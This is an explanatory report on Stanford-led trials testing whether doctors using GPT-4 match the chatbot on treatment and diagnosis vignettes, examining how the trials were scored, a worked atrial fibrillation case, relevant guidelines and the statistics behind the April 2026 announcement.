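# Do doctors using AI match chatbots on treatment decisions? The Stanford-led trials reported in April 2026

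## What was reported in April 2026, and which studies it rests on

On 24 April 2026, Stanford Medicine announced that on difficult treatment decisions, a chatbot had outscored doctors who had only internet search and medical references. Doctors who could also use the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. The data came from a trial that ran from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024 and tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and had replaced several times by 2026. The doctors worked on written cases, so the trial could not show whether any patient would have fared better.

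GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to write answers to written questions. People commonly call such a model a "chatbot" when they use it through a conversation window, as the doctors did here with OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus.

The announcement drew on three papers. The claim that chatbots beat doctors at diagnosis dates from October 2024, and the claim that doctors with a chatbot match the chatbot on treatment dates from February 2025. Only the third paper, from March 2026, is recent, and it is about whether the doctor or the AI should give the first opinion in diagnosis, not treatment.

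### Diagnosis and treatment decisions

Diagnosis means working out which disease a patient has. A treatment decision, which the researchers call management reasoning, concerns what to do next: which tests to order, which drugs to start or stop, when to act and how to follow up, given the patient's wishes and circumstances. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the treatment trial, describes diagnosis as a classification task that often has a single right answer. Management may have no right answer, and every option carries some risk, including "watchful waiting", which is also a deliberate choice.

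Ethan Goh, one of the trial's two lead authors, compares diagnosis and management to using a map app. Diagnosis is like pinpointing the destination, and management is like choosing how to get there, whether by taking back roads, sitting in traffic or waiting for it to clear. The comparison appears in *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025), the release Stanford Medicine put out when the treatment paper first appeared. The release's medical examples include how long before an operation a patient should stop taking blood thinners, and whether a treatment plan should change after bad reactions to similar drugs.

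The researchers' fullest example is a 2-centimetre nodule that doctors happen to find in the upper lobe of a hospital patient's lung. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer, but the right next step depends on the patient and the health system. If the patient is unlikely to come back for appointments, the right step may be an immediate biopsy, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample for examination. If the health system can be relied on to arrange follow-up, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient visit. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan first, and for someone with limited life expectancy, it may be enough to repeat the imaging from time to time and watch for change.

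Armitage's version of the example slightly changes its medical meaning. Goh and colleagues write that the nodule has a high chance of being malignant, while Armitage writes that it has a high chance of "spreading throughout the body". These claims differ because a cancer may not have spread when doctors find it. Armitage also leaves out the patient with limited life expectancy. The April 2026 release kept the altered wording. These changes don't affect the trial's results, but the paper gives the example as the researchers meant it.

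### The three trials

All three trials tested doctors on vignettes, which are written patient cases. The researchers adapted them from real cases and removed identifying details. Doctors typed their answers in their own words. Physicians then scored the answers against a rubric, a list of answers that earn points, without knowing which group each answer came from. The three papers use eleven vignettes in total. Five are on treatment, and the other six are on diagnosis and appear in both the 2024 and 2026 papers.

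The participants were residents and attendings. In the American system, residents have finished medical school and are training in a specialty under supervision, while attendings have completed that training and carry final responsibility for patients. Doctors in each trial were randomly assigned to different conditions. Randomisation tends to even out other differences between the groups, such as experience or skill, so a gap in scores can reasonably be attributed to the tool. The comparison with the AI alone was not randomised. The model answered the cases without a doctor, and the researchers compared its answers with the doctors' answers afterwards.

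The diagnosis trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), came out first. It found that GPT-4 alone outscored doctors both with and without access to it, and that access did not significantly raise the doctors' scores. In *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy*, an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Goh called the lack of improvement a surprise. Armitage summarised the finding as higher "accuracy" for the chatbot, but graders also gave points for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and for the next steps the doctor proposed.

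In this trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, so GPT-4 might have made these doctors slightly worse or somewhat better. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the trial excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, and that it does not prove the two groups equal. The phrase "as well as the chatbot" in the April 2026 announcement needs similar caution, because it also describes a comparison in which the researchers found no significant difference, which may not rule out a real one.

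The treatment trial recruited through the same three centres, Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia, and held its first session one day after the diagnosis trial began. Half of the 92 doctors could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, meaning internet search and references such as UpToDate, and half had conventional resources only. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone also scored higher than the unassisted doctors, but that difference was not statistically significant. Stanford Medicine's statement that the chatbot "outperformed" unassisted doctors is therefore stronger than the claim by Goh and colleagues, who write in the paper only that GPT-4 was "trending toward scoring higher".

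*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was posted as a preprint, a version released before peer review, on 7 August 2024, well before the journal published the results. The preprint already contained the main figures, which were therefore public more than 20 months before the April 2026 release.

The new element in that release was a trial comparing doctors who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own (AI-first) with doctors who wrote down their opinion before seeing the AI's (AI-second). In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote a long set of instructions for GPT-4 to discuss cases with doctors, without training the model further. Both orders produced higher scores than conventional resources, with no significant overall difference between them. Doctors earned points for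 diagnoses, the evidence behind them and the next steps in investigating the patient, so the trial did not directly test which order is better for treatment decisions, such as when to stop a blood thinner.

| | Diagnosis trial | Treatment trial | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Goh and colleagues (2024) | Goh and colleagues (2025) | Everett and colleagues |
| Journal | *JAMA Network Open* | *Nature Medicine* | *npj Digital Medicine* |
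| Doctors | 26 attendings, 24 residents | 67 attendings, 25 residents | 31 attendings, 39 residents |
| Vignettes | 6, on diagnosis | 5, on treatment | the same 6, on diagnosis |
| Testing | 29 November to 29 December 2023 | 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024 | 16 December 2024 to 24 January 2025 |
| Publication | 28 October 2024 | 5 February 2025 | March 2026 |

### What the April release reused and what it added

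Much of the April 2026 text first appeared in Armitage's release of 5 February 2025, which had the same opening, quotations from Jonathan Chen (a senior author of all three papers), Goh's map comparison, the lung example and the list of funders. Stanford University's news site published a lightly edited version of the 2025 release at the time, titled *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI chatbots*. The April release added the trial of who goes first. It still described Chen as an assistant professor, although Stanford Medicine's *Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine* (2026), a podcast announcement from 29 March, had already introduced him as an associate professor.

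Universities often return to earlier work when a follow-up appears, and there is nothing improper in that. But because the old and new results were reported on the same date, a reader in April 2026 could easily have mistaken the treatment result for a new test of the chatbots then in use.

The earlier announcements also left unclear whom the doctors using a chatbot had outperformed. In Armitage's summary line, doctors paired with a chatbot "performed better", with no comparison group given. They did better than doctors without a chatbot, but the trial gave no sign that they did better than the chatbot alone. Chen, who had argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat either one alone, was clearer, saying that the study "challenges us to think about that more critically". *Better Together* (2025), the release on the treatment trial from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center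 in Boston, has the same ambiguity in the first half of its title. The second half, "Physicians Using AI Showed Improved Performance", accurately summarizes the trial's primary comparison, which was between doctors with and without GPT-4.

News coverage merged the papers further. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, Cohen's article for the website The Brighter Side of News, has a headline about diagnosis but opens with treatment. The headline best fits the 2024 paper, although "many diseases" overstates a test of six vignettes. Cohen then writes that the treatment result suggests the strongest performance came from collaboration "rather than either side working alone". The trial does not support that reading, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

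Cohen also presents the 2026 paper as a follow-up to the treatment result, but Everett and colleagues describe it as growing out of the diagnosis trial, where doctors with GPT-4 had scored well below GPT-4 alone. They asked whether a better-designed way for doctors and AI to work together could close that gap. Cohen's article is more careful further down, where it separates the two working orders, gives cases in which the AI made doctors' answers worse, and reports that the researchers called the 2026 findings exploratory.

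### The researchers and their funders

Eight people co-wrote all three papers: Goh, Robert Gallo, Zahir Kanjee, Andrew Olson, Eric Strong, Adam Rodman, Chen and Eric Horvitz. The 2026 trial also reused the vignettes and scoring scheme of the diagnosis trial. The papers are best read as successive steps in one research programme, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

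The trials can fairly be called Stanford-led, though researchers from other institutions also took part. Goh, of Stanford, and Gallo, of the Veterans Affairs health system in Palo Alto, led both the diagnosis trial and the treatment trial. Stanford Medicine named Chen and Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess and Harvard, as the treatment paper's senior authors, but the paper lists a third joint supervisor, Jason Hom of Stanford. Other contributors to the treatment trial worked at the universities of Minnesota and Virginia and at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. Selin Everett, a Stanford medical student, led the 2026 trial, with Chen and Microsoft's Horvitz as senior authors. Stanford Medicine (2024) described the diagnosis trial as part of a coast-to-coast network called ARISE (AI Research and Science Evaluation).

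The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a private charity, funded both the treatment trial and the 2026 trial under one grant. Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center and a Veterans Affairs fellowship in medical informatics also funded the treatment trial. For the 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues also received money from three Stanford programmes and the National Library of Medicine, a federal body. The April release repeated the list of funders for the treatment trial but left out the additional funders of the 2026 trial.

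Horvitz works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, whose model all three trials tested. Neither the treatment paper nor the 2026 paper lists Microsoft as a funder, and Horvitz declared no competing interests in either. Kanjee disclosed book royalties and past advisory fees from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, one of the references that doctors without GPT-4 could use. Kanjee described these payments as unrelated to the study. Kanjee helped write the treatment cases, but neither Kanjee nor Horvitz was one of the three people who graded the answers.

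## Scoring a treatment decision that has no single right answer

Goh and colleagues scored the treatment trial with a marking scheme they wrote for it. Because competent doctors can disagree about management, the researchers first had to decide which answers deserved credit.

### Building the cases and the rubrics

The cases come from "Grey Matters", a series on Core IM, an internal medicine podcast that doctors can use for continuing education credit from the American College of Physicians (ACP). A panel of generalists and subspecialists, including five of the trial's researchers, adapted material from the series into five cases without clear right answers, chosen to cover a broad range of general medicine. Test sessions lasted an hour, and nobody in the pilot sessions finished more than five cases in that time. The researchers asked the doctors to finish as many cases as they could, but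 to put the quality of their answers first.

Doctors read each case in stages, answering questions at each stage, and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived. This imitates a hospital, where doctors often have to act before they know how an illness will develop. When GPT-4 answered alone, it did not work in stages. In the example case shown in the supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the researchers gave it the whole case and all the questions in one prompt, so it already had information about later events when it answered the first question. They ran the prompt for each case five times and graded all 25 sets of answers.

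For each case, a panel of one study team member, two generalists and two subspecialists in the relevant field agreed on a rubric using a modified Delphi process. In a standard Delphi process, experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's views, and revise their own over several rounds until they largely agree. Working separately makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to decide the outcome. Goh and colleagues do not describe how they modified the process or how many rounds the panels needed. The panels gave points for every answer they judged reasonable, and the researchers then refined the rubrics with feedback from two pilot groups.

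Two members of the team also labelled each question by the kind of thinking it tested. With a lung nodule, for example, listing the possible causes is a diagnostic decision, weighing the circumstances that determine the next step is a management decision, and naming the risk factors for cancer is recall. A separate label marked whether a question depended on the details of the case or only on general knowledge. The two agreed on every question.

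Three physicians graded the answers: Adam Rodman, Eric Strong and Kathleen Lane of the University of Minnesota. They practised on answers from ten pilot participants and met to agree on how to apply the rubrics. Two of them then independently graded each doctor's answers to a case, and met to discuss any pair of scores that differed by more than 10%. The grading was blind, but they may sometimes have guessed which answers were the model's. In the published example, the doctors write in abbreviations and the model writes in formal, complete sentences. Rodman and Strong had also helped write the cases.

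The researchers measured the graders' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p* is the share of answers on which two graders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If two graders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The trial used a weighted version, which counts small disagreements less than large ones.

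Across all five cases, kappa was 0.80, which Goh and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. It ranged from 0.58 for case 1 to 0.90 for case 4. The supplement prints only case 4 in full, so readers can't inspect case 1, on which the graders agreed least.

### The published example

Case 4 concerns a 72-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, acid reflux and poorly controlled high blood pressure. She comes to hospital with a perforated gallbladder and an inflamed abdominal lining, and surgeons remove the gallbladder in an urgent open operation. The next day her heart monitor picks up three episodes of atrial fibrillation, each lasting 15 to 20 seconds. The episodes cause no symptoms, and she is otherwise recovering well.

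In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which causes a stroke if it travels to the brain. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) lower that risk but make bleeding more likely, a particular worry soon after an operation. The stress of surgery can also set off atrial fibrillation that later goes away, so doctors have to judge whether the patient has a lasting heart problem.

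In the second part of the case, the woman has no episodes on days 2 and 3. On day 4, the day before she is due to go home, she has a two-hour episode. She again feels nothing, her blood pressure holds steady, and her heart returns to a normal rhythm by itself. The doctor must decide whether to start a full-dose blood thinner.

| Question | Answers that earn points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What further monitoring, tests or treatment does she need on day 1? | Low-dose blood thinner to prevent clots in the veins (1); thyroid test (1); up to two of: heart ultrasound, checking or correcting electrolytes, looking for other triggers such as pain (1 each) | 4 |
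| 2. Would you start a full-dose blood thinner after the day 4 episode, and what would influence you? | Yes (2); her preferences or tolerance of risk (2); a stroke-risk score (2, or 1 for naming only one or two of its components); up to three of: a bleeding-risk score, length of episodes, number of episodes, ultrasound findings, share of time in atrial fibrillation (1 each) | 9 |
| 3. If she starts one, which drug is best? | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, edoxaban, dabigatran or full-dose enoxaparin (3); a heparin drip (1) | 3 |
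| 4. Would you send her home with a portable heart monitor? Which kind, chosen how, and for what purpose? | Yes (1); a Holter or patch monitor (1); up to two of: cost, insurance approval, length of monitoring, likelihood of a lethal rhythm (1 each); using the results to plan blood thinners (1); up to two of: need for rate control, need for rhythm control, need for more tests (1 each) | 7 |

Only seven of the 23 points depend on a definite choice about the blood thinner or the monitor. Another four are for tests and preventive treatment on the first day. The remaining 12 are for naming things to consider and ways to use the monitor's results.

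### Why one doctor scored 21 and another 8

The supplement includes answers from one high-scoring and one low-scoring doctor, with their total scores but no marks for each question. It also includes one of GPT-4's answers, without a score. The marks by question in the next table are therefore this report's own, based on a plain reading of the rubric. For both doctors, they add up to within a point of the total that the trial's graders gave.

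| Question | Maximum | High-scoring doctor | Low-scoring doctor | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests and treatment on day 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Whether to start a blood thinner | 9 | 7 | 0 or 1 | 5 |
| 3. Which drug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Monitoring at home | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Total, this report's marking | 23 | 20 | 8 or 9 | 15 |
| Total, trial's graders | 23 | 21 | 8 | none printed |

The high-scoring doctor wrote a long answer, which asked for electrolytes, a thyroid test and possibly a heart ultrasound. The doctor also calculated the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score, a standard estimate of stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. The patient scores 4, with one point each for age, sex, high blood pressure and diabetes. The doctor would start the blood thinner and said the patient could stop it later if monitoring at home found no more atrial fibrillation. The doctor also considered whether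 she was willing to take the drug, whether she could afford it, and HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk. On the choice of monitor, mentioning affordability and insurance coverage already earned the maximum two points, so the doctor's remarks on accuracy and the length of monitoring added nothing.

The low-scoring doctor answered in fragments. Only the heart ultrasound earns a point among the tests this doctor proposed on day 1. The doctor would not start a blood thinner yet, citing the recent surgery and the length of the episodes, and would instead arrange a monitor and an early cardiology appointment. Asked what would influence the decision, the doctor listed medical history, activity level, blood results at discharge and close follow-up, none of which matches an item on the rubric.

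This doctor lost only two points by declining the blood thinner, and a "yes" with the same brief reasons would have scored 10. A doctor who declined but named all the listed considerations could have scored 21, the same as the high scorer. Most of the 13-point gap therefore comes from how fully the two doctors explained themselves. The score doesn't show whether a doctor who never mentions stroke risk failed to think about it, which would be a real weakness, or considered it and left it out of a hurried answer.

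The high-scoring answer also contains a questionable recommendation. The patient had had only three episodes of 15 to 20 seconds at the time of the first question, but the doctor wrote that she "warrants anticoagulation" and would probably start her on apixaban if she had no bleeding risks. ACP's *Atrial Fibrillation*, the page for a January 2023 podcast episode, gives a minimum of 30 seconds on a heart monitor for the diagnosis, unless a standard 12-lead ECG has recorded the arrhythmia. By that definition, she did not yet have diagnosable atrial fibrillation. The doctor did not specify when treatment should begin and may have had a later date in mind, but a doctor who ordered a full dose on the first day would not have lost any points.

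The researchers adapted the cases so that neither GPT-4 nor the doctors could have seen them before, but a discussion of the same problem was already public on that podcast. Jason Freed, one of the episode's hosts, is also an author of the trial paper. Doctors in both groups could search the internet, so both had equal access to any help the podcast offered.

### GPT-4's answer to the same case

GPT-4 scored about 15 of 23 points. Its first answer included a heart ultrasound, electrolyte checks and a thyroid test but, like both doctors' answers, left out the low-dose blood thinner that hospitals use to prevent clots in the veins. Its second answer included the stroke and bleeding scores and the length and frequency of the episodes, but not the patient's wishes, which were worth two points. GPT-4 earned full marks for naming apixaban or dabigatran, and four of seven points for its answers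 on monitoring.

Some of these marks depend on judgment. GPT-4 suggested a Holter monitor "over a few days", or an event recorder if the episodes were infrequent. Wade's *Atrial Fibrillation*, a repost of the podcast's notes, says a Holter recording usually lasts 24 to 72 hours and may miss infrequent episodes. The rubric describes its patch monitor as a 14-day Holter, so a strict grader might withhold that point and give 14. A generous grader might give 17, crediting the passing reference to longer monitoring and the "further interventions" after the results. This is only one answer to one case, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7% across all its answers, well below the 65% that 15 points would represent.

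The researchers had told GPT-4 to answer yes-or-no questions directly. But when asked whether to start the blood thinner, it replied that it was "challenging to make a definitive recommendation" without more information about the patient. The prompt already included everything the high-scoring doctor had used to calculate the patient's stroke score. GPT-4 named the score and listed most of its components but didn't calculate it.

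GPT-4 doesn't decide, so it earns zero of the two points for the decision, the same as the low-scoring doctor's refusal. But in a hospital, the doctor's colleagues would know to hold off, fit a monitor and book an early cardiology visit, while with GPT-4's answer they would still have to decide.

GPT-4 also invented a medical fact. When recommending a drug, it cited the patient's "stable renal function (CKD stage II)", meaning mild chronic kidney disease. The printed case doesn't mention kidney disease, and its only notable blood result is a falling white cell count. The error was probably harmless here, because a mild kidney problem would not normally rule out either drug. But kidney function can affect the choice. According to the American Heart Association's *2024 Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Management slide set* (2024), the kidneys remove 27% of apixaban from the body and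 85% of dabigatran. False reassurance about the kidneys could be dangerous for another patient. The rubric has no deduction for invented facts, and GPT-4 received all three points for the question.

### Do guidelines support starting a blood thinner?

The panel took a side on a question that cardiologists still dispute by giving two points for starting treatment and none for waiting. In its introduction to the podcast episode, the ACP says that the problem has no clear guidelines or consensus and that doctors' practice differs.

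American guidelines are now somewhat closer to the panel's answer. In joint 2024 advice on heart care around non-cardiac surgery, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology say that starting a blood thinner for new atrial fibrillation "can be beneficial" once doctors have weighed the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. This is a moderate-strength (class 2a) recommendation based on limited data. *2024 AHA/ACC Perioperative CV Management Guideline* (2024), the American College of Cardiology's short summary of the advice, uses even more cautious wording, calling it reasonable to consider a blood thinner.

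The same guideline gives its strongest rating, class 1, to outpatient follow-up to assess stroke risk and check whether the atrial fibrillation has returned. The low-scoring doctor proposed early follow-up with a cardiologist, but the rubric has no point for the appointment itself, only for the monitor and what to do with its results.

An earlier American guideline on atrial fibrillation came out on 30 November 2023, the day of the trial's first session, too late to shape the rubric. The relevant section, reprinted in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2023), covers patients whose atrial fibrillation appears during an acute illness or after surgery. It supports outpatient follow-up to decide whether to start or continue a blood thinner. A doctor following that advice could leave the decision until after discharge.

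European advice is closer to the rubric. *The anticoagulation dilemma in post-operative atrial fibrillation after cardiac surgery*, a July 2026 article, reports that under the 2024 European guideline, doctors should consider long-term blood thinners after both cardiac and non-cardiac surgery for patients at high risk of stroke. But the guideline does not define how much atrial fibrillation a patient must have had, how long treatment should last or how to estimate the risk of bleeding, and the decision for this patient depends on those points.

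Specialists differ in practice too. In *Detection and management of postoperative atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting*, Boriani, Imberti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 158 clinicians, mostly cardiologists, between June 2023 and June 2024. For patients whose heart had returned to a normal rhythm after non-cardiac surgery, 51% reported that blood thinners were prescribed at discharge if the stroke score showed a risk. Another 23% would consider them for all patients without a strong reason against. On those answers, about three-quarters would favour treating the woman in the trial's case. Opinion was more evenly split on a separate question about episode length. Before starting treatment, 45% wanted at least six hours of atrial fibrillation, and the woman's episode lasted two hours.

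Evidence on stroke risk gives the panel some support. Boriani and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 3.7 million patients in which atrial fibrillation after non-cardiac surgery was associated with about four times the odds of a stroke. The evidence that blood thinners prevent those strokes is weaker. *Post-operative atrial fibrillation and stroke after non-cardiac surgery*, a systematic review from September 2025, includes a study in which patients who took blood thinners within 30 days had about half the rate of clots that travel through the bloodstream. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, so the treated patients may have differed in other ways. The review found no controlled comparison of stroke rates with and without treatment and judged the evidence inconclusive.

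Short episodes complicate the decision further. In a study cited on the ACP page, stable outpatients with long-term heart monitors had strokes or similar clots at a rate of 4.9% a year if their longest episode lasted more than about 18 hours. The recorded rate was zero among those whose longest episode lasted between about 50 minutes and three and a half hours, as this woman's did, although the data were compatible with a rate of up to 2% a year. These patients had not just had surgery, so the figures may not apply to her.

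The risk of bleeding, however, is high soon after major surgery, according to *Prevention and Treatment of New-Onset Postoperative Atrial Fibrillation*, another review from September 2025. The *ASPIRE AF Protocol* (2020), a presentation from Canada's Population Health Research Institute, adds that blood thinners may work less well in postoperative atrial fibrillation than in ordinary atrial fibrillation, because the strokes may have different causes. The ACP page, by contrast, describes the relative benefit as similar.

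The institute's presentation describes ASPIRE-AF, a randomised trial that should help settle the question. It compares modern blood thinners with no blood thinner in patients who develop temporary atrial fibrillation after non-cardiac surgery or an acute illness. The trial's entry in the European register, CTIS's *Anticoagulation for Stroke Prevention In patients with Recent Episodes of Atrial Fibrillation*, lists it as still recruiting, with 2,629 participants planned. Richter, Wachter and colleagues (2026) also call for large trials in their April review of the field. For now, either starting a blood thinner or waiting is defensible for the woman in the case. The panel gave its two points for starting one, which will prove to be the wrong answer if ASPIRE-AF finds no benefit.

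### Points for good answers and none off for bad ones

Under the no-penalty rule, which applies to every case in the trial, a doctor who recommends five sensible steps and one dangerous one scores the same as a doctor who recommends only the five sensible steps. The researchers defend the rule by pointing to established exams of clinical skill in the United States and Britain that also give credit without deductions. They add that it makes results easier to interpret and keeps the focus on good decisions. But those exams test only humans. A chatbot can produce long, fluent lists with almost no effort, and ignoring wrong items favours anyone who submits such a list.

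Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not capture harm, which they assessed separately. Rodman rated how likely responses were to cause harm and how serious that harm could be, without knowing which group they came from. He rated 4.2% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 as having a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% from doctors without it. A medium likelihood was less common with GPT-4 (8.5%) than without it (11.4%). The share of responses that could lead to severe harm or death was almost the same, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

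These figures are some evidence that access to GPT-4 did not make the doctors' advice much more dangerous. But they come from one rater, so we don't know whether another physician would have agreed. The paper also gives no harm ratings for GPT-4 alone, so readers cannot tell whether the doctors who matched its score gave safer or more dangerous advice than the model did. The researchers warn that in real use, physicians might have to be the "sole reliable backstop for misinformation".

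The panels capped the points available on each question, which the researchers say was meant to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. The caps do work against extreme padding, as the high-scoring doctor's surplus remarks on the heart monitor show. But below the cap, an extra item can still add a point and never subtracts one, so a doctor unsure which three considerations the panel had in mind would do best to list eight.

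In their August 2024 preprint, Goh and colleagues conceded that chatbots tend to write more than people do, and that the doctors with GPT-4 might have scored higher "merely through verbosity alone". For the journal version, they adjusted for the length of answers, which reduced the advantage of having GPT-4 but did not remove it.

Nobody had tested the rubrics outside the study, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Their evidence for the rubrics is the expert panels, the pilot groups and the high kappa. A high kappa shows that the graders applied the same list in much the same way, but not that a doctor with a higher score treats patients better. Independent specialists could rank the answers without the rubric to see whether they put them in the same order. A harder test would compare doctors' scores with how their own patients fared.

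Goh and colleagues explain that the rubrics cover every answer the panels found reasonable, so no threshold marks good care and a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. The doctors' average of well under half marks therefore need not be alarming. The scoring also limits what a higher score can mean, because the extra points might come from a decision that prevents a stroke or from remembering to mention the cost of a heart monitor.

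## Comparing doctors with GPT-4, doctors without it and GPT-4 alone

Doctors who could use GPT-4 averaged 43.0% of the available points on these rubrics, compared with 35.7% for doctors limited to conventional resources and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to compare the two groups of doctors, and that result is fairly clear. The claims that GPT-4 outperformed unassisted doctors and that assisted doctors matched GPT-4 both depend on the score for GPT-4 alone, which is much less certain.

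### The doctors and their hour

The researchers recruited doctors through email lists at the three centres and paid residents $100 and attendings $200. About three-quarters of the 92 doctors specialised in internal medicine, and the rest in emergency or family medicine. Half had been in practice for less than six years. The researchers randomly assigned 46 doctors to each group, and the groups were similar in seniority, years of practice and past use of chatbots.

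Few of the 92 doctors were expert users. Twenty-two used GPT at least once a week, while 19 had used it once or never. The GPT-4 group got basic instruction in opening and using the program, and a proctor could help with technical problems. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* says the training was deliberately short because hospitals introducing such tools were also giving staff very little training. For GPT-4 alone, however, the research team refined the prompt over several attempts. The difference between assisted doctors and GPT-4 alone may therefore partly reflect the difference between prompts written by mostly casual users and a prompt written by a team that studies chatbots.

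Each doctor had an hour for up to five cases, so each group could have finished 230. The assisted doctors finished 178 and the unassisted doctors 197, according to the paper's tables (its text has 176 and 199). The main analysis included only cases that a doctor had answered through to the last question, and scores were averaged per finished case, so finishing fewer cases did not in itself lower the scores.

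Doctors with GPT-4 have a smaller lead when scores are compared per hour rather than per finished case. Multiplying each group's average score by its number of finished cases gives about 166 points per doctor with GPT-4 and 153 per doctor without it, out of a possible 500. That is a lead of about 9%, compared with 20% per finished case. The score per case is the fairer measure because the researchers had asked for quality before speed, though a busy clinic might care more about the score per hour.

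### How much GPT-4 added to the doctors' scores

The trial's main result is that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). This estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between doctors and between cases. The raw gap is 7.3 points (43.0 minus 35.7).

Such an allowance matters when groups finish different sets of cases. Suppose that everyone scores 50% on an easy case and 20% on a hard one, with or without GPT-4. If one group hands in 40 easy cases and 20 hard ones, it averages 40%. If the other hands in 40 of each, it averages 35%. The raw gap is five points although the tool made no difference to anyone. The model used in the trial, a mixed-effects model, separates these influences. In simplified form,

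score = *a* + *b* × *g* + *d* + *c* + *e*

where *a* is a baseline, *g* is 1 for a doctor with GPT-4 and 0 for a doctor without it, *d* is how far that doctor tends to score above or below the others, *c* is how easy or hard the case is, and *e* is whatever remains. The gain from GPT-4 is *b*, which came out at 6.5. Goh and colleagues don't print average scores for each case, so the paper alone can't show exactly why the adjustment lowered the figure, but they have posted the raw scores on Figshare, a public data repository.

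On the 23-point atrial fibrillation case, 6.5 percentage points is about one and a half rubric points, less than the two points for mentioning the patient's preferences. The two groups' scores also overlapped considerably. The median was 41.3% with GPT-4 and 34.4% without it, but a quarter of the answers from doctors using GPT-4 scored 30.6% or less.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such trials if GPT-4 made no difference. A repeated-measures analysis of variance in the paper's supplement also found a clear difference between the groups. It found that some cases were much harder than others, but found no statistically significant evidence that GPT-4 helped more on some cases than on others.

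However, such variation is hard to detect with only five cases. The main model allows cases to differ in difficulty but assumes that GPT-4 adds the same number of points to each. Its interval of 2.7 to 10.2 points mostly reflects uncertainty about the doctors, and less about whether five other cases would produce the same gain. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that a wider variety of cases might have given different results.

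### Results by type of question

The researchers had labeled each question by type, and they also scored the doctors separately on each type. A question could be labeled as both a management decision and specific to the case, so the rows below overlap.

| Type of question | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Adjusted gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management decisions | 40.5% | 33.4% | 6.1 (2.5 to 9.7) |
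| Diagnostic decisions | 56.8% | 45.8% | 12.1 (3.1 to 21.0) |
| Factual recall | 62.9% | 53.8% | 9.6 (−3.1 to 22.3) |
| Specific to the case | 42.4% | 34.9% | 6.2 (2.4 to 9.9) |
| General management knowledge | 29.4% | 26.5% | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.9) |

The largest gain was on diagnostic questions, which is a little surprising because access to GPT-4 had not significantly raised doctors' scores in the separate diagnosis trial. But the interval around that gain is wide, and a chatbot may have been able to help more with these questions, which were part of treatment cases, than with the puzzles in the other trial.

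The estimated gain from GPT-4 on factual recall, 9.6 points, was larger than the gain on management decisions. It was not statistically significant because it was based on 147 sets of answers, compared with 375 for management, and the scores varied more. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4 helped with judgment but not with facts.

The preprint's abstract overstates the results in the same way when it reports "particular gains in contextual and patient-specific decision-making". The gain was 6.2 points on questions about the particular patient and 3.3 on general ones, and only the first was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for general questions extends to 7.9, so the true gains could easily be the same. To show that GPT-4 helps more with one kind of question, the researchers would have had to test the difference between the two gains. The quoted phrase does not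 appear in the abstract of the journal version.

### Did assisted doctors match GPT-4?

After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 0.9 points higher than doctors using it, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to 9.0. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4 alone scoring anywhere from about seven points lower to nine points higher than those doctors. A nine-point advantage would be larger than the estimated gain from giving doctors the chatbot.

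The interval is so wide because GPT-4's 25 answers, five to each case, hold little independent information. Repeated answers from one model tend to resemble one another, as one doctor's would. The researchers therefore took the cautious approach of treating all 25 as the work of a single participant, so the comparison sets one participant against 46. They would have learned more about the model from many more cases, but little from running the prompt fifty times on each case instead of five.

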